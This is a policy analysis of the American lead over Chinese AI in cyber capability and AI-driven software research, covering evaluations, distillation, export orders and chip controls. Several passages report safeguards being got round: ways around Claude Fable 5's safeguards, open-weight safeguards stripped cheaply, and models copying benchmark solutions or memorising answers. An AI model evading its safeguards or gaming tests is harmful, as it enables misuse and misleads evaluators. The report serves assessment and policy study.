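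### What cheap open-weight models add

A defender outside Glasswing and Daybreak can still run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending source code to an outside AI provider. The NCSC warns that sharing code with a provider may create security, confidentiality and compliance risks (Digital Watch, *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*). Low prices also let defenders search their code repeatedly. In A Security's test, a cheap DeepSeek model missed few of the planted flaws, so a small company could find many ordinary faults without a frontier model.

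The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber agency, notes that researchers have reproduced many of Mythos's published discoveries with cheap open-weight models. In iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the agency concludes that defenders can no longer safely assume attackers will be many months behind. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, since the researcher may know where to look. Still, these reproductions suggest that defenders without a restricted model can start much of the work now.

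Open-weight models most benefit countries with no access to the American programmes. Some of the benefit also reaches those countries' rivals, because a patch to shared open-source software protects everyone who installs it. But when a model spreads freely, defenders have less time to prepare, so open-weight models help them most with flaws that can be found and repaired quickly, and do the most harm where repairs take years.

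### The official advice

The NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes faults that software makers have left in their products for years. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls this a "forced correction", according to Computer Weekly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that he advises organisations to start with internet-facing systems and then work inwards to cloud services and on-premises equipment. He wants them to install updates faster. Installation took three months in the earlier example, and it is the only stage that every organisation can work on without a better model.

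The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends updating by default, except for safety-critical systems, where a faulty update could be dangerous. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* also reports that the NCSC doesn't consider patching sufficient. The agency wants software makers to adopt memory-safe designs and technologies that contain a successful attack, and organisations at higher risk to use dedicated machines for administrators and search their networks for intruders. Those measures still help when an attacker has found a flaw that no defender knows about.

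The NCSC is more cautious, saying that using AI to search for flaws is worthwhile only if an organisation has the people and procedures to discard false alarms, set priorities and make repairs. An organisation that already has a long list of unpatched systems may get more for its money by hiring another engineer to install updates than by subscribing to a better model.

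## What does a lead in software engineering give a state beyond hacking?

A lead in software engineering can help a state build and repair its own software faster and help its AI companies build better models. The first benefit depends on how much of a project is coding, because testing, certification and procurement don't speed up just because programming does. Better models could in principle enlarge the lead by speeding up software engineering further. This feedback is probably too weak so far to sustain itself, though that judgement depends on very rough numbers.

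### Government and military software

Coding agents can do maintenance that nobody would otherwise have time for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of interface errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, because understanding and repairing other people's code is slow. Old government systems whose programmers have retired are hard to maintain for much the same reason.

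But Anthropic owns the code it changes and decides for itself when to release it. Applying its figures to military software is an inference, because they do not come from a defence ministry. Even at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If coding takes a share *c* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes (1 − *c*) + *c*/*s* of its former time.

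The table applies this to a hypothetical project that used to take 12 months. One state's agents make coding eight times as fast, and its rival's agents make it four times as fast.

| Share of the time spent on coding | Leader's project | Rival's project | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.9 months | 10.2 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 80% | 3.6 months | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |

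When coding is a fifth of the work, twice the coding speed brings the project forward by only about nine days.

Faster coding is likely to help less with software that controls an aircraft or a missile than with an internal tool for tracking spare parts. A mistake in control software can kill people, so a changed version may need tests on real equipment and a new certificate before anyone can use it, and faster coding doesn't shorten a test flight. Procurement can also cause delay before coding starts, because the ministry has to negotiate if a supplier owns the code or the contract doesn't cover the change. The spare-parts tool has fewer of these hurdles.

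AI can also speed up some of the checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. A company can tolerate missing the other two-thirds in a service it can repair within hours, but an air force cannot tolerate such misses in flight controls.

Replacing old code is the government task that most resembles PortBench. In both, a working program already defines the correct behaviour. A ministry can run the old and new versions side by side on the same inputs and compare the results, so many of the model's errors would cause delays rather than harm. But PortBench's programs are small, whereas an old payroll system may exchange files with a dozen others that have come to rely on its quirks, and there may be no full list of them.

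A coding lead might matter most for software that troops adapt in the field. Suppose an enemy changes how it jams radio signals, and a drone unit needs new software to cope. The unit can test a change by flying a cheap drone it can afford to lose, so writing the code may account for most of the delay. But a unit with no secure connection can't use a closed model. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but its enemy could download the same one. In that case, the national lead would help only if the developer or the army could install the better model near the front.

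### How better coding could widen the lead

To improve a model, researchers choose an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment on expensive chips and interpret the result. They build the ideas that work into the next model. A better coding agent writes and repairs the experimental code faster, so each researcher can run more experiments and should find more improvements. The next model is better at many things, including coding, so the next cycle starts with a stronger agent.

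This widens a lead only if the leader has better agents than its rivals. A company that sells its best coding agent also helps any rival that can buy access. But companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University. During that time, the leader has a tool that nobody else can use.

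If the leader's research goes 10% faster than its rival's, a four-month lead would grow to 5.2 months in a year, because the leader would make 13.2 months of progress at the rival's pace. If the leader were 50% faster, the lead would grow to ten months. The future size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how much the leader's own agents speed up its research.

### The companies' own measurements

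As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Wider counts of coding activity have the same problem. GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. This roughly 14-fold rise in activity does not measure how much more finished software people received.

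In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the estimate and suggests that a third party survey employees and managers instead. METR (2026) similarly considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

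Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August. The figure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level 4, at which the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February, and Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% describes who does the work, so it doesn't imply that research goes 26% faster.

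OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims a similar milestone, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though the company's chip supply had grown too. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

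The companies reported all these figures themselves, and both benefit commercially from a reputation for powerful coding agents. They also have a reason to be cautious, since claims of rapid self-improvement make regulation more likely. The figures are good evidence that agents do much more of the work than they did a year earlier, but much weaker evidence of how much agents have sped up the development of better models.

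Anthropic's experiments show that AI models can greatly speed up code, but people are still needed to choose what to do next in research. Given code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic also asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

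### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and follow a one-point improvement around the loop:

1. A model that is one point better makes research more productive by some percentage, *x*.
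2. In the long run, *x*% more research effort makes AI algorithms about *x*% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

The loop returns the full point it started with when *x* is about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. Above that threshold, each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates by itself, while below it the effect fades.

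To estimate *x*, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. A rise of 9% per point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of four. Even with the fourfold figure, which they consider very likely too high, the loop appears to be below the threshold. Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach it. The calculation pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of another model.

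A loop below the threshold can still widen a lead enough to matter to a planner, although the effect could be small. If *x* is 9%, a one-point lead adds about 0.6 points, which add another 0.36, and so on. The lead approaches 2.5 points in total, if the rival has only its own weaker agents and both sides' chip supplies stay fixed. If staff had become only twice as productive, *x* would be about 4% and the total about 1.4 points.

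The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The next table shows the threshold under four of these estimates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per index point needed to sustain the loop |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
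| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and it concerns people's work, which is only one input to research. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year now, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, each unit of effort now brings less progress and the threshold is higher. Overall, the loop seems more likely than not to be below the threshold, though this could change because Cunningham and colleagues think *x* has been rising.

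Chips may become the main limit on how much coding agents speed up AI research. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If agents write experiments faster than the company can run them, the extra experiments have to wait for chips. A state whose companies lead in coding but lack chips would gain less from this speedup than a state whose companies have both.

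Safety rules can also slow the loop. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, but the company could not use its strongest model as freely in its own research.

Large gains on one part of the work can also have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one 52 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other step still costs the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI also improves the remaining steps.

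They also think AI progress is more likely to speed up in tasks a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than in everything at once. In that case, a state could gain a large advantage in coding without a similar one in planning a campaign or judging an adversary's intentions.

### What a coding score can tell a planner

In 2026, two of the best-known coding tests turned out to have serious faults. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* warned that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had learned from its published tasks and answers, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly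 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faulty tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty test tasks can make a lead look smaller than it is. If 30% of a test's tasks reject every honest solution, and two models solve 90% and 60% of the rest, they score 63% and 42%, so a 30-point gap on sound tasks shrinks to 21 points. If the weaker model has also memorised the accepted answers to half of the broken tasks, its score rises to 57% and the gap falls to six points, even though its engineering skill hasn't changed. CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified in July, so the 14-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on that test is weak evidence of how close the two models are.

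PortBench is a better guide because its tasks are unpublished, though outsiders can't check them for faults. A wide gap on PortBench suggests that the leader could replace small, self-contained government programs with fewer errors. The benchmark doesn't cover how long certification takes or whether a ministry has the right to change the code. Those facts could determine whether a 38-point gap saves a project months or days.

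Neither test measures much of what matters in AI research. Both give the model a goal and a way to check its work, but a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power. Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, and only some of them involve writing code. The time between successive models and the number of experiments behind each one would tell a planner more about whether a coding lead is speeding up AI research and thereby extending itself, but only the companies can fully report those figures.

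## How do governments assess a lead?

To measure a lead, a government has to test the best models on both sides and gather information about its rival that tests can't reveal. In the United States, CAISI does most of the publicly visible testing. A June 2026 executive order set up a separate, classified process for assessing cyber ability, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the main decision. The published results suggest that China is several months behind in cyber, but outsiders cannot tell whether the classified results agree.

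### Obtaining the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, so it needed nobody's permission and the developer, Z.ai, could not see the tasks. Testing a closed Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, would be harder. American testers would have to send each task to Alibaba's service, where the company could keep a copy, so a held-out test might not stay secret. The model's safeguards would also be on. If more Chinese developers keep their best models closed, CAISI will probably measure those models less well.

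CAISI depends on developers for access to unreleased American models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) added a second route, under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* notes that he did not confirm whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased model.

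The process may be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it rests on government pressure and on companies' judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She writes that in the two months after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks.

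Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the law to require reviews instead. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill with Republican Mike Lawler, which would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, and another 30 if needed. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an NSA review.

### The published tests

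The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. NIST lists further duties for CAISI, including assessing the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security flaws or foreign influence in rivals' systems. However, most of what CAISI has published on the lead consists of test scores.

CAISI builds some of its private tests with universities, other federal agencies and private companies. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale AI and CAISI developed a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions. CAISI also works with the TRAINS taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who test AI for national security risks. As of May, the taskforce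 had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

To turn the scores into a lag, CAISI needs good records of older American models as well as access to new ones.

By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a weak institution with $10 million a year in funding and no permanent leader. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

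CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so Associated Press's further report that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. On November 24, CAISI also asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, which is closer to what a security planner needs to know than the model's score when working alone.

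### The classified tests

The June order told agencies to build a classified process for measuring advanced cyber ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order gives the director of NIST, which publishes the comparisons with China, a consulting role in designing the process. It does not name NIST among those consulted on the capability threshold, so NIST's input on that decision is not guaranteed.

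A covered frontier model also need not be far ahead of its rivals, because the threshold concerns what a model can do, and two countries could both have models above it. In August the White House told developers that open-weight models would be outside the programme, according to ExecutiveGov. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American products. The NSA can still download Chinese models and run the same tests on them. It is not publicly known whether the NSA does this, but if it doesn't, its best cyber tests measure only the American side of the lead.

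The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy because he thinks the testing is really meant to give the government a head start in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

De Mooy proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. The government has long published export limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the cyber abilities that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret. Developers would then know what triggers a review, but one that wanted to avoid it could aim just below the threshold.

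In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), whom the article credits with establishing CAISI, calls for safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. Public tests let outsiders check the government's claims, but developers can train on them. A government probably needs both public and secret tests, and a large difference between a model's scores on the two would be a useful warning.

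### What intelligence agencies add

Tests can show how far behind a rival is, but not how it reached its current level. In September 2026, America's NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed that question jointly in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. This advisory accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

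The advisory describes how the companies avoided detection, which no benchmark could reveal. They bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid their location, and spread requests across many accounts and providers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), signs of such activity include an account that runs day and night without the pauses of a human user.

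The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and greatly shortens their development time. If so, blocking it should lengthen the Chinese lag. But the quantities in the advisory are not enough to establish the agencies' claim. A single Vapor Panda intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens, so the advisory's "billions" could be a modest amount of data. Even so, a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable, and the agencies may have better evidence they have not published.

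The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes a version of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone may download. These details don't refute the main accusation, but a planner should not treat every entry as proof of illicit copying.

### The House committees and the six-month lead

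In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They obtained records from three American companies that use Chinese models (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor), held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings. Their report has a classified annex.

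In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen address the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" the American frontier. They write that it "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee supports this with several pieces of evidence:

- An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.
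- NIST called the same model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.
- Anyone can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.
- An attacker using a DeepSeek model breached several South Korean financial institutions.

The developer's finding is the strongest evidence. It matches Anthropic's ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and CAISI's estimated lag of about four months is also under six months. But Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model by then.

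The other evidence is of little use for measuring the lag. NIST's ranking compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, not with American frontier models. The cost of removing safeguards matters for misuse, but it would be the same whether the model was two months behind or twelve. The South Korean attacker probably did not need a frontier model, so the breaches show what a trailing model can do but not how far behind it is.

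The chairmen are therefore right about building exploits, but their claim is too broad if it covers all cyber operations, because Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 may be up to eight months behind on long attacks. The chairmen have better grounds for doubting the word "safely" than for doubting the number, because a six-month lead does not make an organisation safe if it needs a year to replace a vulnerable system.

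The six-month figure was not settled either. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) opened with an unnamed American AI executive's view that the lead was "closer to three months" than 18. A year later, Mahmood (2026) told the same committee, citing Epoch AI, that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The difference between these figures is not evidence that the lead grew, because the first was one executive's impression and the second was an average over several years.

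In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the section on security risks in the committees' report "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren says this is probably true of any AI system. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but readers without clearance cannot take it into account.

Members of Congress also learn about AI from the companies that sell it. The House Homeland Security Committee says Anthropic gave its members a live demonstration of Mythos in May. Such a demonstration can show that a model finds flaws, but lawmakers would need to see a Chinese model attempt the same task to learn anything about a lead.

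### How fast and how independent?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release (CNAS, 2026). It also argues that officials should assess what Chinese models can do, not only how far behind they are. A hospital's risk, for example, depends on whether attackers' models can break into its network, however good the best American model is. But planners still need to know the lag to estimate how long a restricted model's capabilities will remain exclusive.

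A 72-hour deadline would require much faster assessments than current practice. UK AISI and CAISI took a week to assess Kimi K3, and their report was preliminary. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about two and a half weeks after the planned release of the weights. Computing time need not prevent faster assessments. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench took about 74 hours, but testers could shorten such a run by testing the model on several flaws at once.

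Mistakes are a bigger problem. The Japanese institute's first attempt gave GLM-5.3 a misleadingly low score because the set-up did not suit the model. An agency that published that result to meet a deadline would have told defenders that the new model was much weaker than the old one. A short warning within 72 hours, marked as provisional and followed by a full assessment, would keep most of the benefit of speed, but even that would be demanding for a centre with CAISI's budget.

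CAISI's independence is also in doubt, because it is supposed to promote the industry it measures. When the Commerce Department relaunched CAISI in 2025, it said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly described the cyber results, but DeepSeek was much closer on several other tests.

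The risk of political influence may have grown since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

Political pressure could push the estimate of the lead either way. A department that promotes American AI benefits from a large estimate, while officials who want tighter controls on China or money for cyber defence benefit from a small one. AISI's result for GLM-5.2, which matches CAISI's, is still the best evidence against serious bias in CAISI's cyber work.

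### Britain, other allies and China

In Britain, AISI tests the models, and the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defence. The NCSC can compare AISI's results with what it sees in real attacks. The government has not disclosed how much of AISI's work reaches GCHQ in classified form.

AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it relies on American companies for access to their models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, which cites Politico. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and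 had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

If AISI can test every open-weight Chinese model but not the best American one, it will underestimate frontier capabilities and therefore the American lead.

Other allies face the same problem. Japan's AI Safety Institute could test GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission because the weights were public, but it compared the model with Opus 4.8, which was not the best American model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. These evaluations are meant to enforce European law, so they need not measure one country's lead over another.

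China's public testing also concentrates on safety and regulation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme by CAICT, a state research institute, that includes security tests of coding models and of agents that automate security work. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* describes another state-led benchmark that will cover 31 risks, such as data leaks and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. China also requires a security assessment before certain AI services open to the public, but Compliance Week notes that the rule applies to the service, not the model, and exempts research and internal tools. A model that the army used only internally would seem to be exempt.

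China's closest counterpart to AISI and CAISI has been CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions and experts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its leaders' claims of government support credible but its exact relationship to the government unclear. If the People's Liberation Army or the Ministry of State Security has compared Chinese models with American ones, it has not published the results. Their testers would have trouble making a fair comparison, because they cannot download closed American models and the public versions have safeguards. CAISI's reports partly solve that problem for them by showing how far behind Chinese models are and on which tasks. This is a drawback of publishing assessments, but publishing them is probably still worthwhile because defenders need the same information.

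### What test scores leave out

Planners want to know what a rival state could do with a model, which depends on adoption as well as test performance. A frontier model gives an army little advantage if staff cannot use it on the army's own networks. ExecutiveGov reports that, in a separate directive in June, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their personnel quickly and to use several suppliers rather than rely on one.

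Foreign adoption is difficult to measure, even in business. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models. In August, 60% of the American tokens it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't appear in those records. An army that did the same would be even harder to track, so intelligence agencies would have to learn about its use from human sources, intercepted messages or captured equipment.

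Computing power determines how many copies of a model a state can run. Suppose one state's model succeeds in six of ten attacks and its rival's in one of ten, roughly the difference between the best closed models and Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones". If the first state has enough chips for 100 attacks a day and the second has enough for 600, each would succeed about 60 times a day. The example assumes that every target is equally difficult and that failed attacks have no consequences for the attacker, so it overstates how well the weaker model would do. Even so, a planner who knows only the models' scores could badly misjudge the balance between the two states.

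The need for human review also limits what a state can do with its models. Kosiba said the NSA will always need a person to "double-, triple-check" what its models produce and to make sure the agency complies with the law. A rival that checks less could run more operations with a worse model, though it would make more mistakes. Scores also leave out skilled operators and existing access to a target, such as the old keys that Vapor Panda used in Greece.

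Theft could change the lead faster than any of these. Defense One (2026) explains that stolen AI research lets an adversary close a technological gap without spending the time and money to develop the same capability. Stealing a model's weights would go further, because the thief would have the model itself. A four-month lag could disappear immediately if the thief had enough chips to run it, and would not return until the developer built a better model.

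An estimate of the lead depends partly on how well a few private companies protect their model weights, because a rival could steal them. No benchmark can predict such a theft, and the company may not notice it. CAISI's published scores do not measure this security. In Defense One, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, argues that the United States has to rethink counterintelligence because government is no longer the only holder of the "keys".

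## Which security decisions rest on the size of the lead?

The size of the lead affects whether governments restrict powerful models, control chips and distillation, or limit Chinese models at home. It also affects what Beijing lets its companies export and how much American companies can slow down safely. But an estimate in months isn't enough to settle any of these questions, because nobody has said how large a lead is enough and the lead differs by field. If American companies worked at half speed for eight months, they would lose four months, which is half of an eight-month overall lead but all of a four-month cyber lead.

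### Restricting the most capable models

A government can restrict a powerful model to give defenders time to prepare. This works only for abilities that attackers can't already get from another model.

In June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Checking every user's nationality would have been very hard, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

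The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the apparent trigger was a phone call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told someone in the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said on the programme that he didn't know Jassy's motive. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, later said the brief curbs were meant to protect infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*).

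Anthropic disputed the danger. It said officials had described only one method, asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the order gave defenders no extra time, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, but outsiders cannot check either side's claim because the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail.

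The strongest objection to such orders is that defenders lose the models too, in this case for 19 days, nearly a sixth of a four-month lead. McGuire supports regulating powerful models and thinks export controls are useful, but he criticised the administration for improvising. He pointed out that the order cut off Canadians while loopholes still let China obtain the chips that make such models. He wants officials to publish what companies may and may not do. Such a rule could require comparing each new model with the best one attackers can already obtain, which would have shown whether Anthropic's objection was correct.

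### Chip controls

The argument for controlling chips starts from computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this gap should put China about 13 months behind, and it estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measures.

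These figures give a rough way to convert a computing ratio into months of lag. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months if all four add the same amount. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese computing would change under two policies. One would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The other would enforce strict limits on renting and smuggling and stop licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The months in the table are Rhodium's ratios converted at this rate, and they leave out distillation.

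| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed through American companies | 7 times (9 months) | 5 times (7.5 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (12 months) | 17 times (13 months) | 5 times (7.5 months) |

Rhodium and IFP count computing differently, so the differences between the cells are more informative than the values themselves. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, which would add about three months to the lead. By 2030, China's own chip production could matter as much as American policy. If distillation keeps closing half of any gap, the three-month gain would shrink to about a month and a half, so chip controls work better alongside measures against distillation.

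In November 2026, a new BIS rule barred Chinese developers from renting American computing in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying it to them. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) had delayed its releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. The suggestion that the Chinese lag could reach nine months is based on these reports.

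Earlier enforcement also affected supply. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory seem to matter even more. 80,000 Hours also reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

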